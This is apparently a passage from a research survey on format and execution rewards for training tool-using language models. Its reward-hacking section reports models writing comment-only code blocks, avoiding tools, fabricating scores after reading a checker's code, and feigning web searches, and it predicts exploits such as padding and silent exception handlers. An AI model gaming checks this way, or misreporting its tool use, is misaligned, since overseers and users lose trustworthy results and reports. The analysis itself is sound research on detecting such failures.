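Answers were correct 72% of the time when the code ran and 30% of the time when it failed. Chang's group calls successful execution a strong predictor of a correct answer, and a statistical test confirms the association. But the code also ran in 83% of the wrong answers. If fixing all the failed code raised the accuracy of those responses to 72%, overall accuracy would increase by 3.2 percentage points. This estimate is generous because it attributes the whole accuracy gap to failed code and none of it to problem difficulty.

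THOR also shows the effect of repairing failed programs. When a program fails at test time, the system can delete the end of the reasoning that led to it and have the model rewrite that reasoning and the code, up to four times. For a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-Math, this raised the share of programs that ran from 89.6% to 98.7%, but accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 61.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share rose from 82.0% to 99.0% and accuracy from 78.5% to 79.8%.

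Rewriting the code but not the reasoning before it helped less. Accuracy reached 60.3% for the smaller model and stayed at 78.5% for the larger. These differences are small, but they suggest that some crashes result from a bad plan, which a reward for clean execution would not necessarily improve.

The counts also show why an extra penalty may be redundant. If crashes caused the entire 41-point gap in accuracy, each one would already lower a model's expected reward by 0.83 on a scale from −1 to +1. For Bai's model, the figure is 0.46. The true figures are probably lower. Li's penalty of 0.5 is added to this implicit penalty, so the total could easily exceed the harm a crash does.

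### Rewarding the step instead of the whole response

THOR uses an execution reward in training, but keeps it separate from the answer reward. In the main part of training, a rollout earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Chang and colleagues drop rollouts with failed code from this part, because some failures come from the sandbox and the model should not lose reward for them.

The system trains separately on the failed steps. For each one, it goes back to a point shortly before the failure and samples 16 new continuations, each with a short piece of reasoning and one program. A continuation earns a reward if its program runs, and GRPO compares it only with other attempts at the same step. The execution reward is therefore never combined with the answer reward in a total where one could offset the other. It also applies only where the model has already decided to write code, so it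 gives the model no reason to avoid the tool.

Adding these exercises raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.7% for the Qwen2.5-Math model and from 77.7% to 78.5% for the Qwen3 model. The Qwen2.5-Math model improved on all six benchmarks, and the Qwen3 model improved on five and did not change on the sixth. This consistency makes the result more convincing than a single average would be. But the gains are small. On AIME 2024, the Qwen3 model's improvement from 71.7% to 74.2% amounts to three more correct answers out of 120. The exercises also added up to one training query for each ordinary one, and Chang's group did not compare this with putting the same effort into more ordinary rollouts.

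The model could still earn the reward in these exercises by writing a trivial program, since the reward checks only that the code runs. THOR may limit this by continuing to reward correct answers in the main part of training and by excluding programs with only trivial operations from the supervised examples that come before it.

Execution also helped choose among finished answers. Sampling eight responses and keeping the one with the highest share of working code gave 63.3% accuracy for the Qwen2.5-Math model and 83.2% for the Qwen3 model, slightly above the 62.9% and 82.4% from choosing by consensus. This selection does not update the model, so the model cannot learn to tailor its code to the check.

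### Why Tool-R1 gained and TORL did not

Chance is the simplest explanation for the difference between the two direct tests. If neither reward had any effect, one experiment could easily show a gain of four questions while the other showed no visible change. A true gain of 2.4 points would also be hard to detect, because an experiment with accuracy near Tool-R1's would need about 3,800 independent questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

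If the difference is real, the task and the starting model probably matter, because a model that already writes working code has less to gain from a reward for doing so. Tool-R1's general-purpose model had to learn unfamiliar functions for searching the web, reading files and inspecting images, and to follow rules about which libraries it could import. Li's model came from a family trained for mathematics, and its task needed only ordinary Python. In Chang's measurements, the larger 7-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote code that ran 87.1% of the time before any further training.

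The limits on tool calls may have contributed too. Tool-R1 allows up to ten steps, so a program that crashes early in a rollout can still be repaired, and because the reward is averaged, the crash lowers the score only a little. Li's limit of one call leaves no chance to run a corrected program. A crash therefore already lowers the answer reward sharply, and the additional penalty adds little to the training signal.

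The form of the reward also favours Tool-R1, because Li's penalty can lead a model to avoid the tool, while Tool-R1's reward can only discourage extra calls. Tool-R1 also selects moderately difficult questions, so the execution term alone decides the update in few groups. None of these explanations has been tested separately. Doing so would require training the same model on the same task with a bonus and with a penalty, with several runs of each.

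### Partial credit in text-to-SQL

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The query is the answer and must run to be correct, so a model can't avoid losing reward for failed code by writing no code. It can still write a simple query that is likely to run instead of a more complex one that might fail.

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, use a reward with three levels:

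- 1 if the query returns the same result as the reference query
- 0.1 if it runs but returns a different result
- 0 otherwise

One reward for text-to-SQL training gives 1 for a correct query and 0.1 for a wrong query that runs. In a GRPO group where every query is wrong, normalization gives the 0.1 as much effect as a reward of 1 would have. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 71.8% on the test set of BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large databases, and ranked first on its single-model leaderboard. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, another system uses the same two values.

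Yao and colleagues describe their reward as based solely on execution correctness, but its middle level is an execution reward in the sense used here. They report no run without it, so their results don't show whether the 0.1 helps. They also tried more finely graded rewards, but none brought a significant improvement, and some led to what they call "lazy" behaviour, in which the model pursued easy short-term rewards instead of a correct query. They give no figures for this.

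Even the top level of reward can go to a query that badly misrepresents the question. In the training sets that Yao's group used, many reference queries returned no rows, so any query that ran and found nothing would match them. The group removed about 1,400 examples from BIRD and 1,700 from another dataset, Spider, because they had this problem or others, such as slow queries.

To make the reward less sparse, *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) adds partial credit for selecting the right parts of the database, textual overlap with the reference query, valid syntax and a favourable judgement by another model. Yao's group compared this design with their own simpler reward, using the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. The model trained with the simpler reward scored 66.5% on BIRD's development set and 87.2% on Spider's test set, against 64.2% and 81.4% for Reasoning-SQL.

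The comparison is less informative about execution rewards than it seems, mainly because both rewards give credit for valid queries, so any difference between them would concern the other partial rewards. The two groups also filtered their training data differently, and the figures for Reasoning-SQL come from its own paper, which may have used an extra step to select the relevant tables. *Reward Blindness* (2026), a theoretical analysis that trains no model with its proposed reward, still presents the two rewards as rival positions.

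Experiments that remove one reward term at a time suggest that rewarding executability helps. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026) kept the reward for a correct result throughout. Removing the grammar reward, which encourages executable SQL, lowered performance by 3.78 points, the largest drop for any term. Removing the format reward lowered it by 3.39 points, because the parser more often failed to separate the reasoning from the answer. *DSL-R1* (2026), which trains a search agent to write queries in a special-purpose language, reports that removing any of its reward terms, including those for format and execution, reduced accuracy.

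These results are more favourable than any from mathematics, and the difference may be due to the structure of the task. A model solving a mathematics problem can recover from a crash by reasoning in words, as Bai's model often did, but a query that doesn't run is always a wrong answer. A model also has more basic errors to unlearn in an unfamiliar query language, like the one in *DSL-R1*, than in Python.

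There are other ways to get valid queries besides a dedicated reward. The survey describes a 32-billion-parameter Databricks model whose training improved executability without a handcrafted reward function. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) lets the model run queries while it is reasoning and use the results. Its syntax error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.9%, which the paper attributes to this method. At an error rate of 4.5%, eliminating every syntax error could raise accuracy by at most 4.5 points, which would require every repaired query to be correct.

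## How models collect the extra reward without doing the task

Li and colleagues suspected that penalizing failed code had taught their model to write overly simple programs, but did not measure the programs. Other groups examined their models' output and found clearer cases of reward hacking. In each case, the model met the condition for the reward but violated an assumption the designers had made, for example by writing a code block that contained no code. The reward formulas also imply further exploits, but these are predictions rather than observations.

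### Code blocks with nothing in them

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed the plainest case in *DeepEyesV2*, while preparing to train a model that answers questions about images by running Python and searching the web. In pilot runs, they trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, by reinforcement learning without a cold start.

Without a tool-use bonus, the model occasionally wrote Python at first, but the code was often buggy or failed to run. The model gradually stopped writing code and settled on brief reasoning followed by an answer. The break-even condition for writing code could explain both this and the early fall in code use in the ZeroTIR runs.

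Hong's group then added a bonus for generating code, which they took from an earlier system, DeepEyes. At first, the model wrote correct code that ran. With more training, it wrote exactly one code block per question, typically containing only placeholder comments, which Python ignores.

A larger bonus would not have prevented this. Suppose that the model answers correctly with probability q when it writes no code, that real code changes this probability by Δ, and that any code block earns a bonus b. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the expected rewards are:

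- no code: q
- real code: q + Δ + b
- comments only: q + b

If the bonus is large enough, writing real code earns more reward than writing no code. But a block of comments earns the same bonus, so real code earns more than comments only if Δ is positive, however large the bonus is. The bonus therefore determines whether the model writes a code block, while the block's contents depend on the answer reward. This also holds if only right answers earn the bonus.

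Working code probably came first because a model trained on ordinary programs rarely writes an empty block. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the spread of a behaviour during reinforcement learning depends on how common it was beforehand as well as on its advantage under the reward. A made-up example shows how this can delay an exploit. Let q be 40%, let real code lower accuracy by 10 points, and let the bonus be 0.5. The average rewards are then 0.4 without code, 0.8 with real code and 0.9 with comments only. If each behaviour grows exponentially at a rate equal to its average reward, the shares of rollouts change as follows:

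| Training time (arbitrary units) | No code | Real code | Comments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 83.9% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 92.9% | 6.9% |
| 60 | 0.0% | 19.9% | 80.1% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 96.8% |

Real code takes over early because it starts 100 times as common as comments. A designer who ended this run at time 20 would conclude that the bonus had worked.

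The comments, which Hong and colleagues call non-executable, could still earn an execution reward. Python runs a block of comments without an error, so the block would count as code that parses and runs under a formula like Tool-R1's. Requiring printed output would exclude the block, but a program that prints a constant would still pass.

The evidence for the placeholder comments is qualitative, because the paper's plots of the pilot runs show the number of tool calls and the length of responses but not the share of code blocks that contained only comments. Hong's group concludes that existing models of this kind cannot reliably learn complex tool use through reinforcement learning alone. They therefore train their final system first on worked examples with error-free code and correct answers, then by reinforcement learning with only accuracy and format rewards. Their conclusion may not extend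 to simpler tools, since DeepEyes learned to crop images without such examples. A crop request needs coordinates, so a model cannot leave it blank, although it could select the whole image.

### Tools that the model stops calling

*S1-VL* (2026), a technical report from ScienceOne AI, describes a model that stopped using its tool. The model has 32 billion parameters, answers scientific questions about images, and can write Python to crop or enlarge part of a picture. Its original reward combined three scores:

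R = 0.5 × answer + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × tool efficiency

The answer score was 1 or 0. The consistency score averaged judgements of whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether the last cropped image contained enough information to answer the question. To discourage redundant calls, the efficiency score was 1 for zero or one tool call and lower for more. During training, the model stopped calling the tool.

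One call did not lower the efficiency score, but the cropped image it produced could fail the consistency check. Suppose the reasoning always supports the answer, and consistency depends only on the reasoning when there is no crop. A correct answer without a call then earns 1. With one call, it earns 1 if the crop passes the check and 0.85 if it fails. If 40% of crops fail, failed checks lower the reward by 0.06 on average, so a call has to raise accuracy by more than 12 percentage points to increase the expected reward. *S1-VL* gives essentially this explanation and adds that direct answers were more stable early in training.

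ScienceOne AI fixed the reward with two changes. A response without a call now gets an efficiency score of 0, and any response with at least one call gets a separate bonus. Each term has a weight of 0.1. Together they add 0.2 to the reward for a response with one call, 0.195 for two calls, and 0.1 for eight calls, the maximum. ScienceOne AI reports that the model stopped avoiding the tool and that the training reward became more stable.

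The repair reverses the incentive. If 40% of crops fail, a call now adds 0.14 on average before any effect on the answer. Under the printed formula, calling the tool increases the expected reward even if it lowers accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The text of *S1-VL* also states that a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0, but the formula omits this rule. The rule would weaken the incentive without removing it. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without the tool would still gain from calling it as long as its accuracy stayed above 51%.

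The revised terms also don't check the content of the call. A crop of the whole image contains everything in the original, so it might pass the consistency check. Code that only prints a number produces no image to check. These are predictions from the reward's design. The training makes such calls less likely, because the model had a cold start on tool-use examples and the questions in this stage came from a collection that ScienceOne AI had filtered for useful image operations.

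Benchmark results suggest that training with the repaired reward was useful overall. Without this stage, the model's score fell from 91.38 to 86.40 on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, and from 77.70 to 73.60 on MME-RealWorld-CN, which covers real-world scenes. But *S1-VL* shows that unnecessary calls can hurt performance. During supervised training, ScienceOne AI normally removed image operations from examples in which they contributed little. When it left them in, the model called the tool in many cases where it wasn't needed, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 58.40 to 51.35. A bonus for any call encourages the unnecessary calls that this filtering was meant to prevent.

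Normalization can also reduce tool use, even when the reward depends on the quality of each call. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to score calls. A call counts as good only if it is necessary for the task and well made. Later calls tend to score lower because earlier mistakes carry over. When they normalized all the call scores in a group together, as plain GRPO would, the tool-using model learned to make fewer calls.

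Suppose four rollouts each make one search that scores 0.8, and two of them make a second search that scores 0.5. Normalizing all six scores together, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.14, turns 0.8 into +0.71 and 0.5 into −1.41. A rollout with one search then totals +0.71, while a rollout with two totals −0.71, even though its raw scores add up to more. Ma and colleagues instead normalize each turn separately, comparing second searches only with other second searches. Every search in this example then gets 0, so stopping early has no advantage.

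On seven question-answering datasets, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 2.36 calls with the shared normalization and 2.72 with the separate one. (The paper discusses this result under GRPO, but the table of call counts is labeled PPO.) In a comparison under GRPO, accuracy was also lower with the shared normalization, at 41.18% against 42.47%, which suggests that the drop in calls was not simply a gain in efficiency. The effect is much milder than the complete avoidance in *S1-VL*.

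Avoidance can also follow from a format reward, as it did with FrameThinker's video agent.

### Correct form without substance

A model can make a sensible tool call and then ignore the result. Ma and colleagues show two examples from models trained without their call scores. In one, the model was asked who wrote the song "Lord Have Mercy on the Working Man". According to the search result, Kostas wrote it and Travis Tritt recorded it. The model repeated this correctly in its reasoning, searched once more, and answered Travis Tritt.

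In the other example, the model wrote a program for a competition problem, but the calculation was too complex for the library it used, and the run returned nothing. The model tried the same code again, then wrote that the output indicated a remainder of 336. The correct answer was 321.

A format reward or a tool-use bonus would have treated these calls like any others, because such rewards depend on what the model writes before the tool replies. Only the wrong answers lowered the reward, so the rollout that guessed 336 would have earned the full reward if the guess had been right. Ma's group chose these examples to illustrate the benefit of their method, so the examples do not show how common the problem is.

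A related behaviour is misstating a tool's output or inventing results and attributing them to a tool. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a GPT-5 model to label this and other misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. They found it in 65 per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 207 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. The labels do not identify a cause, so the increase cannot be attributed to any particular reward.

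Submitted files can also have valid form but no real content. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from 2025 and earlier multi-step tasks with tools and recorded improper shortcuts. One task required the agent to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. The checker confirmed only that a report contained three numeric performance scores and that a model file existed. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code and inferred that the checker never loaded the model. It then made up plausible scores and saved an empty file. The submission passed the checker, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

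R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9% of its runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training. R1-Zero's training included a format reward, but the two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison links shortcuts to reinforcement learning in general but doesn't show that the format reward caused them.

If a program checks only for the tags around a reasoning section, a model could earn the format reward during training by leaving the section empty or copying the question into it. This is a prediction. The problem would matter most when the model can already answer without reasoning, because the outcome reward then provides no incentive to write any reasoning.

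To test whether a model ignores tool results, one could change the tool's reply and check whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer whatever a search returns, the search contributed nothing, even if the answer is right.

### Padding and hidden errors

Tool-R1's execution reward, the share of parsed blocks that run, allows two exploits that follow directly from its formula. One is padding, which means adding trivial blocks to dilute earlier failures. Suppose that a rollout has four blocks that parse, of which two run. With Tool-R1's weight of 0.3, trivial blocks change the reward as follows:

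| Trivial blocks added | Share of blocks that run | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.090 |

Padding the rollout with six extra blocks brings it to Tool-R1's limit of ten steps. The resulting reward gain of 0.09 would outweigh a drop of up to 9 percentage points in the chance of a right answer. If every rollout in a group is wrong and they differ only in that one is padded, GRPO would reinforce the padded rollout as strongly as it would a lone right answer.

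Padding is nevertheless a poor way to exploit this reward. It helps only after a failure, each added block raises the score less than the one before, and the total never quite reaches the score for code that always runs. A model would score higher by avoiding risky code from the start. Padding would work better in a design like SEARL's, where each successful call adds to the total.

In a related ablation, Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with scores that measured only the quality of each call, not whether it was necessary. The model made too many calls and had the lowest accuracy in the comparison. Scoring only necessity reduced the number of calls but may have made each one worse, and scoring both gave the best results. These scores came from a trained model and rewarded each call separately, so the result supports the prediction for rewards that add up over calls more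 than for Tool-R1's average.

The other exploit is to hide errors by wrapping Python code in an exception handler, which specifies what to do if the code fails. If the handler does nothing, the program continues and an outside check detects no error. In the example above, handlers around the two failing blocks would raise the share of blocks that run without an error from 0.5 to 1. This would add 0.15 to the reward, which is more than six padding blocks would add, and use no extra steps. Under Li and colleagues' penalty, hiding every failure would avoid the full 0.5 deduction. However, a handler cannot hide a syntax error in its own block, because the block never starts to run.

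Exception handlers that print the error are good practice, because they give the model the same information as a crash and may let the rest of the program finish. Harmful handlers discard the message or replace the missing result with a default such as 0, which the model may then use as if it were real. All of these handlers earn the same execution reward, so the reward would encourage handlers in general, and the share of code that runs would stop measuring whether the code worked.

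In their ablation of Tool-R1, Zhang and colleagues report correct answers but not how many blocks were trivial or contained handlers, so the ablation cannot show whether the model learned either exploit. Counting trivial blocks and blocks with handlers before and after training would be a simple test. A rising execution rate would be more convincing if both counts stayed about the same.

### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

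OpenAI has observed an exploit of this general kind in ChatGPT. With GPT-5.1, the chatbot began using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and describe it as a new form of reward hacking. According to OpenAI's summary of the same research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour the company tracked in that model.

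The behaviour continued in later models. Williams and colleagues found it in 11 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. They had forecast the GPT-5.4 rate by replaying earlier conversations and having the new model write the next response. This gave 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. An exploit that involves tools can therefore be much rarer in a test than in actual use.

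Neither document identifies which reward caused calculator hacking. Calling it reward hacking implies that training favoured it. A bonus for using the browser, whatever the purpose, would explain the pattern, but this is only a suspicion.

Even a reward for the right answer might not discourage the behaviour. The call is well formed and runs, and the arithmetic may be correct and useful. But it gives the false impression that the model looked something up, and a check of the final answer would not detect that.

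### Whether learned exploits spread

An exploit would be more worrying if a model that learned it on one task then took similar shortcuts on other tasks. Thaman summarizes two studies from 2025 that found such effects. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on many harmless reward hacks. The models then hacked rewards in new settings, and in some cases behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack rewards while writing code with tools. In some tests, these models then deceived or acted in ways that resembled sabotage, although some countermeasures reduced the effect.

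The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests as an explanation that a model may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, which can work wherever an imperfect evaluator sets the reward. As Thaman describes them, neither study isolates a format or execution reward. A model that writes an empty code block to earn a bonus might have learned a general strategy or only a habit that suits one prompt.

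The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to examine when training would favour reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to obtain reward, over behaviours that earn high reward without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win, and enough diversity can make it dominant even if it is very rare at first. A plausible reason is that a trick for one checker helps only on the tasks that use it, whereas reasoning about what a checker rewards can help on all tasks. This result comes from a toy model, not from observations of trained systems.

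Exploits could also spread without any reasoning about rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from population genetics to study how training changes traits that the reward does not score. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into the effect of selection, which depends on how strongly the trait covaries with success, and the effect of changes in the trait between generations.

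In one experiment, researchers trained a model with GRPO to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They tracked activity patterns in an early part of the network and updated only the later layers, so that the measurement could not change. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately accounted for how often these patterns appeared, although they were not part of the reward.

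In principle, auxiliary rewards can also reinforce traits that are only correlated with what they measure. A format reward will favour short responses if they are more likely to have the right tags, and an execution reward will favour simple code if it is more likely to run. These side effects can carry over to any task with a similar prompt, especially when every task uses the same tags and code tool.

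To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train a model to exploit a format or execution reward on one set of tasks and then test it on others. If the exploit appeared only where the prompt and tools were the same, it would probably be a habit. If the model also found different exploits under unfamiliar checkers, that would be evidence of a more general tendency to seek reward.

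## Designs that tie the extra reward to the task

An auxiliary reward is easy to exploit when a rollout can earn it whether or not it succeeds at the task. Designers have responded by making correct format a condition for other rewards, giving bonuses only for correct answers, using only penalties, or dropping auxiliary rewards. None of these changes guarantees that a tool call contributed to the answer, because a rollout can reach a correct answer even if its code block contains only comments.

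### Correct format as a precondition

*Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine and Python. Its system, AutoTraj, gives any malformed response a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward is the F1 score of the answer, plus a bonus for good reasoning if that score is above zero.

*Agent World Model: Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the format of calls at every step and ends the rollout with a reward of −1 at the first malformed call. Rollouts without such errors receive 1 for completing the task, 0.1 for completing part of it and 0 for anything else. Tool-N1 (2025), which trains models to write tool calls, gives a reward only when the format and the call are both right.

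| Response | AutoTraj | Agent World Model | Tool-N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | −1 | −1, and the rollout ends | 0 |
| Well-formed but wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Well-formed and right | 1, plus any bonus | 1 | 1 |

In all three designs, a wrong answer in perfect format earns nothing. Under GRPO, however, the −1 for malformed output works as a format reward. If every rollout in a group fails but only one is malformed, training discourages that one at full strength. Under Tool-N1's rule, all of these rollouts earn 0, so the model learns nothing about format until it makes a correct call.

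AutoTraj also scores a right answer in a malformed response (−1) below a wrong answer in a well-formed one (0). Zeng and colleagues' penalty produced the same ranking, and training with it collapsed for one base model. AutoTraj's model was first trained on about 13,000 examples in the required format, so it should break the format rules less often. Gong and colleagues' ablations do not remove the format condition, so the effect of that condition alone is unknown.

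Agent World Model provides more direct evidence, because Wang and colleagues trained agents both with and without the format penalty. With the penalty, format errors quickly fell to a low level and the average rollout took about 27% less time. Without it, more than 20% of rollouts still had format errors after 50 training steps, and the share of training tasks completed levelled off below 40%.

Some of the rules the agent learned from the penalty were specific to this system. The agent must start by calling a function that lists the available tools, and must not call it again. It must also write some reasoning at each step, use only tools that exist, and supply arguments that fit the tool's definition. With an outcome reward alone, the agent could take a long time to learn a rule like the one about listing tools, because the task itself doesn't require it.

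Another rule gives the agent −1 unless, after listing the tools, it successfully calls at least one other tool. An agent that finds no suitable tool and says so is therefore penalized, while one that makes a pointless but valid call is not. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why their models gained little on the part of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard that tests resistance to hallucination, which includes declining when no tool fits. The scores are only weak evidence for this. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 76.42 to 70.80, but the 4-billion model barely changed (73.93 to 73.70) and the 14-billion model rose slightly (77.94 to 78.37). The training tasks also contained no cases in which the agent should refuse, which could explain the 8-billion model's drop without the penalty.

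Ending a rollout at the first error can also discourage long attempts. Suppose each call has a 5% chance of being malformed. An attempt that needs ten calls then has about a 40% chance of ending with a reward of −1. An agent that gives up after two calls loses only 0.10 on average, so the long attempt is better only if more than 51% of the attempts that finish without a malformed call succeed. With an error rate of 1%, the threshold falls to about 8%. The rule therefore suits models that already write mostly valid calls, as the Qwen3 models in this experiment probably did. Models that make more errors may learn to stop early, as FrameThinker's video agent did when it learned to answer at once to avoid malformed actions.

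### Credit in layers

Even in a correctly formatted call, some parts matter more than others. With additive partial credit, as in *ToolRL*, a call to the wrong tool can earn points because its arguments happen to match. In the earlier example of a weather lookup for Paris in Celsius, a call to a historical weather tool with the same two arguments would earn three of the four points, the same as a call to the right tool with the wrong unit.

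*MATCH* blocks this by scoring the call in layers. The right tool name earns 0.4. If the name is right, a fully correct set of argument names adds 0.3, and if those are right too, fully correct values add another 0.3. The historical lookup now earns 0, the right tool with the wrong unit earns 0.7, and the right tool with the unit left out earns 0.4. *MATCH* still keeps a small format term outside the layers.

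The ablation used the training data from *ToolRL* and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It compared the layered reward with an all-or-nothing reward, which served as the Tool-N1 baseline, and with the additive reward from *ToolRL*. It did this both with all the training examples and with a curriculum that selects examples near the limit of the model's current ability:

| Examples | Reward | API-Bank | Function-calling leaderboard |
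|---|---|---|---|
| All | All-or-nothing | 60.47% | 53.91% |
| All | Additive | 64.32% | 57.73% |
| All | Layered | 66.67% | 59.62% |
| Curriculum | All-or-nothing | 64.82% | 57.38% |
| Curriculum | Additive | 65.33% | 60.05% |
| Curriculum | Layered | 72.19% | 62.87% |

Additive partial credit beat the all-or-nothing reward in all four comparisons, which agrees with Qian and colleagues' finding. The training setup may have favoured partial credit, because all-or-nothing scores often tie in groups of only four responses. Larger groups would produce fewer ties, so the all-or-nothing reward could do relatively better with them.

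Layered credit beat additive credit in all four comparisons too. The rows that use all the examples best isolate the reward's effect, because the curriculum in the other rows uses the reward to estimate each example's difficulty, so changing the reward also changes the training data. In the rows with all the examples, layered credit scored 2.4 points higher on API-Bank (14 more correct answers, if the percentages refer to 597 questions) and 1.9 points higher on the leaderboard. Differences this small between single scores could be due to chance, although that is less likely because they favor layered credit throughout the table.

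The exact weights matter less than having layers. With the curriculum, seven ways of dividing the credit scored between 69.3% and 72.5% on API-Bank, all above the additive reward's 65.33%. Together, the curriculum and the layers raised accuracy over *ToolRL*'s published results by 6.5 points for a Llama model, but by only 0.7 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.2 points for the 3-billion model.

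The formula also has a loophole, because it matches each reference call with the best unused call to the same tool and ignores any calls left over. A model that is unsure of the unit could therefore earn the full reward by writing one weather call in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Extra guesses waste only a little time in a harmless lookup, but they would be a serious fault with a tool that sends payments or deletes files. A penalty for each surplus call would close the loophole.

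### Bonuses only for right answers

Search agents sometimes give up before finding the evidence they need. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, encourage more searching with a bonus for tool calls that depends on the quality of the answer. A judge model gives the answer a grade of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward R_acc is 0.9 times that grade. The bonus is

R_effort = min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15) × R_acc

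For a fully correct answer, ten calls add 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to the reward, for a total of 0.945. Forty calls add 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, for a total of 1.035. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however many calls the agent makes.

Because the bonus is at most 15% of the accuracy reward, it cannot lift an answer above one with a better grade. An answer graded 0.75 earns at most 0.776 with the full bonus, less than the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no tool calls. But the reward also includes penalties of up to 0.4 for format errors and 0.5 for repeated content, which can put a better-graded answer below a worse one.

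The bonus still encourages unnecessary calls among rollouts with correct answers. LexiHorizon trains on groups of 16 rollouts with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes advantages the same way. If all 16 answers are fully correct, but one rollout makes 40 calls and the others make ten each, the long rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26. Training would strongly favour the longer search even if its last 30 calls found nothing new.

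Training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's scores on three search benchmarks, from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, from 32.0% to 35.9% on WebWalkerQA and from 36.4% to 38.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. Nong and colleagues did not train a version without the bonus, so its contribution to these gains is unclear. In two runs with the same bonus, removing older search results from the model's context raised the average number of calls from 29.5 to 54.9. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, so it cannot directly explain why rollouts became that long.

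Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus for right answers more directly in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two models to answer questions about images using a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. In one variant, a response earned an extra 0.1 if it called the tool and answered correctly.

To measure the tool's contribution, each saved version of the model was tested on the same questions with and without the tool. A *call gain* is a question that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it. A *call harm* is the reverse. For Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, the bonus greatly increased calls, both on questions that the model failed without the tool and on those it already answered correctly. Call gains and call harms both rose. When the model called the tool on a question it could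 not otherwise answer, its chance of success improved only modestly. The bonus changed the behaviour of Qwen3-VL much less, since that model had already been trained with the tool.

Ma and colleagues report these effects as changes in gains and harms, and give no overall accuracy figure for the bonus. They conclude that the bonus mainly made the model call the tool more often and did not lead to sustained improvement on hard questions.

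Needless calls increased because the bonus can reward a call that doesn't improve accuracy. Since only right answers earn the bonus, this incentive is strongest on the questions where the model needs the tool least. Suppose a model is right with probability s without the tool, and calling the tool changes this by Δ. The expected reward is s without a call and 1.1 × (s + Δ) with one, so calling earns more when Δ > −s/11. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time without the tool, a call raises the expected reward even if it lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points. If the model answers correctly only 10% of the time, a call that lowers accuracy by 1 point reduces the expected reward.

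The extra reward would be better aimed at questions the model gets wrong without the tool but right with it. Ma and colleagues suggest rewarding such corrections and penalizing tool calls that turn a right answer into a wrong one, but they did not train a model this way. Finding out which questions qualify would require extra rollouts without the tool.

More tool calls alone would solve only part of the problem. Ma and colleagues examined the version of Qwen2.5-VL trained without a bonus, looking at questions it had failed without the tool since the start of training and still failed with the tool available. They judged that the model should have used the tool in 82 of 100 sampled cases where it made no call. In the 99 cases where it made a call, it cropped the wrong area 52 times, and another 37 times it cropped the right area but answered incorrectly.

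AutoTraj's bonus for good reasoning depends on the answer too. A separate model scores the whole rollout, and AutoTraj adds 0.2 times any positive score to the reward if the answer shares at least one word with the reference. Removing this bonus lowered average performance on four benchmarks from 34.95 to 28.97. Most of the difference came from AIME 2024, where the score fell from 23.33% (seven correct answers) to 3.33% (one). Scores on the other three benchmarks fell by an average of 1.3 points.

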